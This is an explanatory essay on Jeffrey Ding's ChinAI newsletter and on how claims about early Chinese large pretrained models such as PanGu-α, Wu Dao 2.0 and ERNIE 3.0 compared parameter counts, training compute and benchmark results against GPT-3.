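# ChinAI's coverage of early Chinese large pretrained models, 2020 to 2022

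## ChinAI, the models it covered and what a parameter count measures

ChinAI is a weekly English-language newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China and technology, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence and adds his own comments. By 2021 some of that writing concerned large pretrained models, neural networks that developers train on a very large general body of text or images and then apply to many tasks. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced the most famous of these models, GPT-3, in May 2020. Over the next fourteen months Huawei, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, a government-backed research institute) and Baidu each presented a Chinese counterpart.

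Some observers concluded from these models that Chinese laboratories were now close behind American ones, while others thought the models were less capable than the parameter counts in the headlines suggested. Much of the disagreement comes from a few numbers that are easy to misread, and from who was reporting them.

### How an issue works

ChinAI grew out of an internship. In McKinsey Global Institute's podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding recalls that he was a master's student at Oxford when the Centre for the Governance of AI, a new research group there, advertised for interns and preferred people who knew Chinese. While researching a report on China's AI development, he found a 500-page book on Chinese AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. He translated chapters and emailed them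 to colleagues, who liked them, and the weekly email became a newsletter. Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* archive dates issue #10 to May 2018, which suggests that the newsletter began that spring. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) counted 48 issues by April 2019, and ChinAI #184 marked the newsletter's fourth birthday and 10,000 subscribers in 2022. Ding was a doctoral candidate at Oxford and a researcher at the Centre in January 2021, and by early 2022 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

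Early issues were simple. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14* (2018), Ding gave most of the space to one essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, listing a few of its points and linking to the full translation and other readings. By 2021, issues had a more regular format: a note on where the Chinese text came from and why it mattered, Ding's takeaways, a link to the complete translation, and four recommended readings.

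A quotation about Alibaba from ChinAI #126, published in January 2021, could come from a trade journalist, the company, an anonymous commenter or Ding himself. The main text is an article on the closure of Alibaba's AI lab from aitechtalk, a Chinese outlet that covers the AI industry. Ding includes Alibaba's reply that the lab had not closed and was now part of its cloud division. He also translates readers' comments. In the most popular one, a reader contrasts Alibaba's wish that 90% of its research reach the market with Huawei's willingness to fund work aimed at 2035 and beyond. Ding frames the story as another example of a point he had made "again and again", that Western observers "consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities".

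In ChinAI (2019) #73, an anonymous contributor reporting from BAAI's first conference called the work of BAAI and of Peng Cheng Lab, a government laboratory in Shenzhen, "ambitious and wide-ranging". Under a separate heading, "Jeff's thoughts", Ding was much less enthusiastic. A BAAI dean had told the audience that the institute had released the world's largest object-detection dataset. Ding looked up the paper and found that the dataset was the work of Megvii, a facial-recognition company, and that the acknowledgements listed BAAI as one of three funders. He doubted that BAAI added much to leading-edge technical research, though he made an exception for its work on ethics and safety. He also thought people often overstated the importance of supercomputing benchmarks, because it matters whether the machine is one fast integrated system or a lot of scattered hardware added together. The parameter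 counts of 2021 would raise a similar question about what was being added together.

### Why translate at all

*What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019) argues for translating Chinese writing on AI into English. Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments within a day or two. The China Project also quotes Ding as saying that most Chinese researchers can read English anyway, while most of their English-speaking counterparts can't read Chinese. English-speaking observers therefore judge Chinese AI with little first-hand knowledge, and Ding thinks they overestimate it. He blames this partly on sensational media and interest groups, and partly on ignorance of Chinese companies' technical work.

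His best example is an essay about Tencent by Li Guofei, who is well regarded among Chinese investors. The essay was publicly available in Chinese and drew on interviews with Tencent insiders. It reported that departments treated customer data as private property and did not share it, that the algorithms still profiled users imprecisely, and that the engineers who worked only on improving algorithms were "pitifully few". This picture was less impressive than the one in English headlines, which described China's technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley on AI.

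Ding also warns against technonationalism, the habit of treating a technical achievement as a measure of national strength or independence. The warning applies to any talk of China "catching up", because the people and institutions involved do not divide neatly by country. Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing, had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies.

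I think the record suggests that the argument applies only partly to large pretrained models, if Huawei's PanGu-α is the test case.

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) is a technical report written in English. A week after the release, Clark (2021) told readers of *Import AI 247*, an English-language AI newsletter, that the team had trained its largest version on far fewer tokens than GPT-3 was trained on (tokens are the words and pieces of words in which developers count training text). English readers could therefore learn the basic facts without a translator, but they lacked the conversation among Chinese engineers about the project, which ChinAI looked for.

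Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that he usually translates something he really enjoyed reading that week, and he was already convinced that Westerners overrate Chinese AI when he began covering the new models. His selections are therefore a good source of informed doubt, but not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

### The models and the issues

Most of the dates and sizes below come from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models by Ding and the political scientist Jenny Xiao. The survey is separate from ChinAI, and its judgements are Ding and Xiao's jointly. BAAI announced the figure for Wu Dao 2.0, which Global Times reported in *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). The entry for GLM-130B matches the developers' page, Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* (2022).

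| Date | Model | Developers | Stated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | CPM | BAAI, Tsinghua University | 2.6 billion |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 200 billion |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | 1.75 trillion |
| July 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 10 billion |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion |
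| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, BAAI, Zhipu.AI | 130 billion |

For PanGu-α, Ding and Xiao give 207 billion where Zeng and colleagues say "up to 200 billion"; nothing turns on the difference.

These ChinAI issues bear on the models, one of them directly and two through the institutions around them:

- #141, *The PanGu Origin Story: Notes from an informative Zhihu Thread on PanGu* (May 2021). Zhihu is a Chinese question-and-answer site where engineers and researchers discuss new models.
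- #73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, on the institute that later announced Wu Dao.
- #173, *Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation (LUGE) by Baidu* (early 2022), on Baidu's test datasets for Chinese language models.

The last of these does not discuss ERNIE 3.0, but in it Ding compares an announcement with its outcome, as he usually does. Baidu had promised 100 Chinese datasets within three years of the 2020 launch, and ChinAI pointed out that there were 36 in 2022. ChinAI also covered many subjects besides large models. Ding's four favourite issues of the year, listed in ChinAI #184, were about jokes on AI failures, a badly specified AI wolf, an online group opposed to dependence on technology, and a white paper on computing power.

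### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the parameter count is how many it has. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a piece of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The parameter count does not measure how much text the developers used for training, and a very large model trained on little text may perform poorly.

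Training compute takes account of both. It is the total arithmetic spent on training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a handy approximation:

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating each token to the others in the passage.

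GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Large totals often appear in petaFLOP/s-days instead of FLOP. One petaFLOP/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so training GPT-3 took about 3,646 petaFLOP/s-days. Ding and Xiao report 3,650, a figure they take from the Chinese server maker Inspur.

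GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Some press reports give 499 billion, which is the size of the dataset. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists five collections of text that add up to 499 billion tokens, but the training run drew on them unevenly, going through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of the main web crawl. As a check, using 499 billion in the formula gives about 6,060 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, two thirds more than the reported total.

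PanGu-α's figures can be misread in the same way. Clark gives its dataset as 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, against 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, but the token count shows that the larger dataset did not mean more training.

The formula can also be used to find errors in the secondary literature. The table in Ding and Xiao lists a training compute of $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, which a one-petaFLOP/s machine would finish in forty minutes. The 10 billion parameters and 375 billion training tokens in the same row imply about $2.25 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, nearly ten thousand times as much. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the table lists $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but the paper's text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The parameter and token counts, or the figures in the text, are a better basis for comparing these models' compute than the table's compute column.

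Even between two dense models, the one with more parameters is not always better. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with roughly the same amount of compute. According to Ding and Xiao, the race to build ever larger models slowed after that.

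### Why 1.75 trillion is not ten times 175 billion

Wu Dao 2.0 is the only mixture-of-experts model in the table. In such a model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects one or a few of them to process each token. Developers can therefore add experts, which increases the parameter count, with little change in the arithmetic per token. The formula above still works as a rough guide, but only if it uses the number of parameters active on each token instead of the total.

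Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, shows that a model can have far more parameters than another but use less compute in training. It has 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao list its hardware as 512 Nvidia V100 chips for ten days. A V100's top speed on this kind of arithmetic is about 125 trillion operations a second, so the run used at most 640 petaFLOP/s-days. Real runs fall well short of top speed, but even this maximum is less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

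So Tsinghua University was counting total parameters when it described Wu Dao as the world's largest natural-language AI model. Global Times compared it with another mixture-of-experts model, Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. That comparison is still loose, because two such models with equal totals can use very different numbers of parameters on each token. Estimating the compute used to train Wu Dao 2.0 would require its active parameter count and the number of training tokens, but Ding and Xiao could not find a paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

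## The case that Chinese labs were catching up

The best evidence that Chinese labs were catching up is the performance, rather than the size, of one of the smaller models, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0. It had 10 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of GPT-3's total. In July 2021 an English version ranked first on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests on which Google and Microsoft were also competing, and scored slightly higher than humans.

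### How Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0

*ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) criticized models like GPT-3 for learning only from plain text, which does not represent knowledge explicitly, and for reading only from left to right, which made them relatively weak at comprehension tasks.

To supply knowledge, Baidu added a knowledge graph, a database of more than 50 million facts, each made up of two things and the relation between them. The team paired a fact, such as "Lu Xun, author of, *Diary of a Madman*", with an encyclopedia sentence that mentioned both the writer and the book. The training program then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence, and the model had to fill in what was missing. It could use the sentence to work out the relation, or the fact to work out the words.

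To improve comprehension, Baidu divided the network into a large shared part that processes all the text and two much smaller parts on top of it. One of the smaller parts processes text in both directions for comprehension, and the other works left to right for writing. Baidu trained the model on 375 billion tokens, more than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

It is hard to tell how much the knowledge graph helped. Sun and colleagues tested the fill-in exercise on a much smaller ERNIE model, where it added 1.8 and 1.6 points on two datasets for identifying how two named things are related. These gains are modest, and they came on the kind of task that the exercise most resembles.

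### Records in Chinese and in English

Sun and colleagues report that ERNIE 3.0 beat the previous best results on 54 Chinese-language tasks, 45 in comprehension and nine in text generation. The margins varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 95.4% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, but only from 85.99% to 86.10% on one test of matching questions with the same meaning. Many of the earlier records belonged to smaller models, including Baidu's own ERNIE 2.0. CPM-2, an 11-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua and BAAI, was closer in size. ERNIE 3.0 beat it by 0.6 points on a reading test and 5.6 points on primary-school mathematics problems.

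These records are good evidence of fast progress within China, but weaker evidence of how close Chinese labs were to American ones, whose models seldom appear in the comparisons. Google's multilingual model mT5 does appear, and ERNIE 3.0 beat it on all four datasets where Sun and colleagues give scores for both.

SuperGLUE allows a more direct comparison. It has eight tasks, and the benchmark's own server, not Baidu, scores the entries. For this competition Baidu trained a version of ERNIE 3.0 on English text from Wikipedia, books, news and web pages. For the three tasks that have two measures each, the table shows the average of the two.

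| Task | What it tests | Human score | ERNIE 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a short passage | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| CB | Whether a statement follows from a short text | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| COPA | Choosing the more plausible cause or effect | 100 | 97.4 |
| MultiRC | Finding every correct answer to a question about a passage | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| ReCoRD | Filling in a missing name using a news article | 91.5 | 94.5 |
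| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 100 | 97.3 |
| Overall | | 89.8 | 90.6 |

ERNIE 3.0 scored higher than people on four tasks and lower on the other four. Its overall lead comes from MultiRC, where people got only 51.9% of the questions completely right. Without that task, the human average would be 93.1 and ERNIE 3.0's would be 92.7.

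Baidu's lead over American models was also small, at 0.2 points. An entry from Google had scored 90.4 and Microsoft's DeBERTa 90.3, so both had already passed the human score. The result still supports the claim that Baidu had caught up on this benchmark.

That is a narrower claim than it sounds, because developers competing on SuperGLUE usually fine-tune their models, meaning that they train them further on examples of each task. A model can top the table this way without being generally able. ERNIE 3.0's own results in Chinese show how much fine-tuning can matter. Sun and colleagues also tested the model zero-shot, with no further training and no worked examples in the prompt:

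- On OCNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.8% with fine-tuning and 44.3% without. There are three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.
- On CSL, which asks whether keywords belong to a scientific abstract, it was 84.5% with fine-tuning and 55.6% without. Guessing would score about 50%.
- On C3, a multiple-choice reading test, it was 87.6% with fine-tuning and 52.6% without, slightly below a 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α.

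ERNIE 3.0 still did better than the other Chinese models on most of the zero-shot tests. When annotators rated text it wrote without fine-tuning, it had the highest average accuracy score of the four Chinese models compared, though that score was only 0.88 out of 2. But GPT-3 was famous for doing new tasks from a prompt with few or no examples, and first place on SuperGLUE is poor evidence that Baidu had matched that ability.

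### Scaling up to Titan

In December 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab extended the same design to 260 billion parameters. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, report the best results on 68 datasets and call Titan the largest dense Chinese model so far. They chose a dense model because, as far as they knew, no mixture-of-experts model had outperformed the dense ones. GPT-3 was also dense, so it is fair to compare the two models' parameter counts, and Titan had more.

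It would be stronger evidence still if its developers had used as much training compute as OpenAI did. Ding and Xiao suggest that they nearly did, giving 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days for Titan against 3,650 for GPT-3. This looks like a misreading. Wang and colleagues do mention 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips, but as an estimate for training "a huge model like GPT-3" on 300 billion tokens. They put the arithmetic at $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and

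$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{8.64 \times 10^{19}} \approx 3{,}634\ \text{petaFLOP/s-days}$$

The two totals are almost equal because both describe GPT-3, so the higher figure is no more reliable as an estimate of Titan's compute than the much lower one in Ding and Xiao's table.

### What BAAI claimed for Wu Dao

At its annual conference in June 2021, BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0 alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and, as Ding and Xiao recount, claimed new records on nine international benchmarks. The tasks included labelling images, generating images and learning language tasks from a few examples. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reports BAAI's claims that its models had beaten OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching images with text. BAAI's list of results, which Analytics India Magazine reproduced in part, also put Wu Dao ahead of two lesser-known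 models, UC2 and M3P, at matching pictures with captions in several languages.

These records belonged to separate models released under the Wu Dao name, and no single system held them all. Some were impressive individually. In January 2021, OpenAI had announced DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter model that draws pictures from written descriptions. By late May, researchers from Tsinghua, Alibaba and BAAI had CogView, which had 4 billion parameters and, they reported, did better than DALL-E on a standard image dataset. A gap of about four months, with a smaller model, is better evidence of how quickly Chinese teams could follow than 1.75 trillion parameters.

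There was much less evidence of how Wu Dao compared with GPT-3. In Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), the transcript of a podcast interview, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, said that his team had not compared the system with GPT-3 "because we cannot get the API", the online service through which OpenAI let customers use the model. BAAI could still compare its scores with those OpenAI had published, but it could not give both models the same prompts, so differences in the prompts may account for part of any gap.

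Observers at the time had reason to take size seriously, because larger models had generally been better. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* said the link between parameter count and sophistication had "held up remarkably well". "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer," BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said at the conference, according to Du. Zhang compared a large model to a power plant that turns data into intelligence for other applications. Huang Tiejun, who ran the institute, expected only the "biggest, best performing few" to reach the market.

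### Pride, blockade and duty

Du wrote that BAAI saw itself as "the OpenAI of China", and that its senior members could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Huang went further and spoke of a "School of Beijing" in AI research. The state-run Global Times called Wu Dao a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and credited BAAI's FastMoE software with helping to break through "foreign technological bottlenecks".

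That phrase referred to a real bottleneck. Google's software for training mixture-of-experts models required Google's own chips, while FastMoE ran on ordinary graphics processors. But FastMoE used PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, so BAAI had removed one foreign dependency while relying on another.

Fear of exclusion was as important as pride. OpenAI did not offer its GPT-3 service in China, and a BAAI expert warned in an official video in 2021 that such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade" if language models became an important strategic resource. He likened developing large models to "an arms race in AI" and said BAAI had a "duty" to release models "under China's discourse leadership". The translation comes from Ding and Xiao's 2023 survey, not from ChinAI, and they present the remarks as an example of technonationalism.

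Chinese developers also had a practical reason to build their own models. In December 2020, *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) described applying GPT-3 to Chinese tasks as "still challenging". Zeng and colleagues said they built PanGu-α because access to existing models was limited and the training data was mostly English, which made up 92.6% of the words in GPT-3's data. The largest Chinese text collections they knew of held about 300 gigabytes, so they assembled their own from nearly 80 terabytes of raw data. A Chinese company would have needed a good Chinese model even if relations with the United States had been perfect. These projects are therefore not in themselves a sign of technonationalism, and a model built to fill a gap in Chinese-language models need not match the best American ones.

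Tang, who led the project that the press treated as a national triumph, gave a more modest account of catching up. He described three stages: following GPT-3 and DALL-E, building something comparable with OpenAI's work, and building the best. He placed the second stage at "now or beginning of next year", so he thought his team had only just finished the first. He said that Chinese researchers were "still learning" from experts in the United States and Europe, and that this science was "not for China" but for the whole world.

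### The argument from home-made hardware

PanGu-α supports a different kind of claim, that China could train a very large model without American chips. Huawei and its partners trained it on up to 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, using Huawei's MindSpore software. Ding and Xiao quote a passage in which the Huawei researchers advertise a "domestic full-stack software and hardware ecosystem".

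Training the model was difficult because it was too large for one chip. Zeng and colleagues say that storing its 200 billion parameters takes about 750 gigabytes, and training takes several times more, while a single chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and split the large calculations within each layer into eight parts, which spread one copy of the model over 128 chips (16 × 8). Sixteen copies worked on different pieces of text at the same time, using all 2,048 chips. The team also arranged the pieces so that the chips that exchanged data most often had the fastest connections.

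A system like this can work well even if the model it produces is mediocre, so PanGu-α's short training does not undo the achievement. But few other developers followed Huawei's example. Ding and Xiao count only three of their 26 models as explicitly trained without Nvidia chips: PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BaGuaLu, a 2022 model that ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer.

Titan doesn't belong on that list because Baidu used Nvidia V100s as well as Peng Cheng Lab's Ascends. The total is still three, because Ding and Xiao's table lists only Huawei Ascend hardware for another model, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu. Of the other 23 models, the table lists Nvidia chips for 16, including Titan, and doesn't name a chip maker for seven. The number of models trained without Nvidia could therefore be somewhat higher than three, but Nvidia was clearly the usual choice.

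Titan also shows why developers might have preferred it. Wang and colleagues found that the Ascend chips were good at low-precision arithmetic but poor at handling small or variable-sized inputs, which are common in language models. Baidu's engineers had to convert variable inputs to fixed sizes and redistribute the layers among the chips. After the second change, throughput more than doubled with only 22% more chips, so the default arrangement had wasted much of the hardware.

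ERNIE 3.0, the model with the SuperGLUE record, ran on 384 Nvidia V100s. The strongest evidence for Chinese performance and for Chinese hardware therefore comes from different models, and neither shows that a lab could have both. Tang did not think China was independent yet. He told Eye on AI that ending collaboration with the United States would at least delay Chinese research, "because we do not have powerful chips".

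## The case that size overstated capability

PanGu-α was, as far as its developers knew, the largest Chinese language model of its time, and it is the clearest example of a model whose parameter count was a poor measure of its ability. Ding covered it in ChinAI #141 through a Zhihu thread on the model's origins. The developers' technical report gives its training and test results, and describes the model's limits more openly than the headlines did.

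The press usually presented PanGu-α to English-speaking readers as Huawei's model. But *PanGu-α Introduction*, a project page from Peng Cheng Lab, a government laboratory, describes a joint team "headed by" the lab and says that all the training took place on the lab's computing platform, Cloud Brain II. Zeng and colleagues thank Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University and two Huawei divisions.

VentureBeat misreported even the parameter count, writing that PanGu-α had 25 million more parameters than GPT-3 when the difference was 25 billion.

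### A very large model, briefly trained

The team prepared a dataset of about 259 billion tokens for the largest version of PanGu-α. Ding and Xiao report that training stopped after 40 billion tokens, and the training curve in the technical report ends at about the same point. The model was therefore trained on at most about 15% of the dataset.

One table in the technical report lists how many times the training passed through each source of text, for example 3.65 times through the public datasets and 0.85 times through the web pages. Multiplying these figures by the size of each source gives about 318 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as the model processed. The most likely explanation is that the table describes a full run that the team planned but didn't finish.

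The team also cut the number of chips from 2,048 for the first 130,000 training steps to 1,024 for the next 130,000, because it wanted the rest for other experiments. The model's prediction error was still falling when training ended. Zeng and colleagues concluded that their models were "still under-trained" and might have great potential to improve.

With 207 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, the usual approximation for a dense model gives

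$$6 \times (2.07 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5.0 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Ding and Xiao give two higher figures, $5.83 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in their table and 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or $6.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, in their text. The second may include recomputation. To save memory, the PanGu-α team discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token. Replacing the 6 in the formula with an 8 gives $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, close to the second figure. Recomputation uses chip time but doesn't train the model on more text, so the figure calculated with 6 is better for comparing models.

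| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.19 | 5.0 × 10²² | 16% |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 37.5 | 2.25 × 10²² | 7% |

All the compute figures in the table come from the same formula. PanGu-α's compute rises to 22% of GPT-3's if the highest published estimate is used instead. The ERNIE 3.0 figure corrects an error in Ding and Xiao's table.

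PanGu-α had about 20 times as many parameters as ERNIE 3.0, but its training used only about twice as much compute and a ninth as much text. The larger model was therefore the less thoroughly trained of the two. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, about 100 times PanGu-α's ratio.

Ding and Xiao think that a shortage of compute hurt the performance of some Chinese models, including PanGu-α and PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Alibaba cut PLUG's planned training time from 120 days to 35, which used an estimated 427 petaFLOP/s-days. By the same formula, that is still enough for about 230 billion tokens, or more than eight per parameter, so PLUG's training was cut short far less drastically than PanGu-α's. The decision to move half of PanGu-α's chips to other work suggests that the team had to choose between experiments on a limited machine. It could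 have given the largest model more time by taking time from the others.

Other Chinese developers did use as much compute as OpenAI. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, from October 2021, had 245 billion parameters, and Inspur reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of training, about 12% more than for GPT-3. If Inspur counted recomputation for its own model but not for GPT-3, the real margin was smaller or even negative, but Yuan 1.0 would still have used far more compute than PanGu-α. A large parameter count therefore did not always mean that training was cut short.

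Ding and Xiao are not entirely consistent about using size to judge capability. They say that parameter counts can serve as "a rough proxy for performance" and cite PanGu-α as one of the large models that show China was not far behind, but later in the same paper they report that its training stopped early. The proxy works best when developers train larger models on enough text, and PanGu-α is a bad example because it was trained on too little.

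### The published scores came from smaller versions

The PanGu-α team trained three models, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters, but published scores on standard Chinese language tasks only for the two smaller ones. For the largest, which was the model in the headlines, the technical report gives one numerical measure of quality (perplexity) and samples of the model's writing.

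Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For a passage of $N$ tokens, where $p(x_n)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On web text, the three models scored 19.33, 17.69 and 15.59, from smallest to largest. The largest model predicted text best, despite its short training, but its perplexity was only 12% lower than that of the middle model, which was one sixteenth its size. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can answer questions or follow an argument.

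The 13-billion-parameter model's scores give some idea of what the family could do. Zeng and colleagues tested it few-shot, with only a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training:

- On WebQA, a set of factual questions, it gave exactly the right answer 5% of the time without examples and 31% of the time with eight. This is good evidence that it could learn from a prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous.
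- On two reading tests, CMRC2018 and DRCD, its answers exactly matched the correct ones less than 10% of the time, even with examples. The tests normally ask a model to mark the answer in the passage, but the team made its models write the answer themselves, so this was a demanding measure.
- On CMNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 46%, against 51% for the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score about 33%.

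Some of the better-looking scores came from easier versions of the tests. In IFLYTEK, a model sorts descriptions of apps into 119 categories. The team's method needed a separate calculation for each category, so to save computing time the team gave the model only four choices per question, the right one and three random wrong ones. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 80% when given examples, but guessing would have scored 25% on this version, compared with less than 1% on the full test.

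The only outside model in these comparisons was CPM, the 2.6-billion-parameter model from BAAI and Tsinghua. PanGu-α's 2.6-billion-parameter version beat CPM on 13 of 16 tasks in the few-shot tests, according to the published scores (the accompanying text gives 14). Because the two models were the same size, training data is a more likely reason for the difference than scale, and Zeng and colleagues give the same explanation. The result is creditable, but it doesn't indicate whether a 200-billion-parameter Chinese model could match GPT-3.

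Summaries tend to omit these details. PCNL describes PanGu-α as a 200-billion-parameter model with strong few-shot learning, though the published few-shot scores come from versions at most a fifteenth that size. Ding and Xiao's table likewise lists "superior performance" on few-shot and zero-shot tasks for the 207-billion-parameter model.

The largest model's writing is harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues say that people would find about 90% of its output acceptable in the kinds of writing it did best, including poetry, summaries, dialogue and fiction, but they don't say how many examples they checked or who rated them. The samples are uneven. The model correctly named the capitals of China, the United States, Japan and Australia, but when asked how clever cats can be, it wrote about cats that had had facial cosmetic surgery and enjoyed fishing. The team admitted that the model's long answers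 contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences.

Its summaries had problems too, although the team considered them a particular strength. One prompt was a news article on how Huawei's car business had moved from internet-connected vehicles to self-driving software. The model's summary left out this change and attributed Huawei's position partly to its experience with "big data", which is not in the article. The headline it generated for the same article did include the move to self-driving software. A few chosen samples like these can show that a model sometimes writes well, but not how often.

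### Wu Dao 2.0 and the 1.75 trillion parameters

PanGu-α's developers published enough information for readers to discount the headline claim. Much less was available about Wu Dao 2.0, which BAAI announced five weeks later. BAAI called it "the world's largest ever" model, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Du was fairly careful with this claim, writing that BAAI had overtaken OpenAI in who could train the model with the most parameters, but other writers made stronger claims.

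Later that month, ArnoldIT's blog post *AI* (2021) said that Wu Dao had surpassed GPT-3 and quoted the reporter Andrew Tarantola as saying that Wu Dao had been "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters". This is a mistake, because models train on data such as text and images, not parameters. A reader could easily think that Wu Dao had learned from ten times as much material as GPT-3, and BAAI had not published a paper that would let anyone check.

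Wiggers wrote in *AI Weekly* that the release of Wu Dao 2.0 showed how much work remained before the United States could close its "AI gap with other world superpowers".

Ding and Xiao wrote in 2023 that Wu Dao 2.0 "was overhyped in a few ways". Their main objection is that it was not one model with abilities ranging from writing to predicting the shapes of proteins, as some reports implied. It was a collection, which included these four:

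| Model | What it worked with | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 2.0, also called CPM-2 | Text | 11 billion (dense); 198 billion (mixture-of-experts) |
| WenLan 2.0 | Images and text | 5.3 billion |
| CogView | Pictures drawn from descriptions | 4 billion |
| M6 | Images and text | 100 billion (mixture-of-experts) |

The sizes come from Ding and Xiao's survey, and the M6 figure dates from March 2021. According to Tsinghua University, the protein work belonged to a separate tool called Wen Su. The largest model in the table has about a ninth of the advertised 1.75 trillion parameters, and even that figure is a mixture-of-experts total. Good results from CogView or WenLan therefore don't show what a 1.75-trillion-parameter model could do.

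English-speaking readers could have known that Wu Dao was the name of a group of models. When BAAI presented the first version in March 2021, the headline of Synced's *China's GPT-3?* used the singular, "Superscale Intelligence Model". But *Large Language Models for Chinese*, a short summary based on Synced's reporting, described it as "four models collectively called Wu Dao".

Ding and Xiao also object that some comparisons with GPT-3 were doubtful because the prompts may have differed, and that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. They cite BAAI's own launch announcement for both points. The lack of a paper makes the most famous Chinese model of 2021 poor evidence for either side, though it doesn't show that the model was weak.

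Another comparison in Tsinghua's account makes the project look better than it should. According to the account, one Wen Yuan model with 198 billion parameters needed only 320 graphics processors to run, "while GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, uses 10,000 GPUs". But 10,000 is the number of processors in the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI to train models on. Running a trained model takes far fewer. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which would fit on about a dozen chips of the period. The two models also differ in architecture, since GPT-3 is a dense model and the Wen Yuan model is a mixture-of-experts one.

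### What Ding said about Wu Dao, and when

The detailed objections above are from the 2023 survey, and they are Ding and Xiao's joint judgement.

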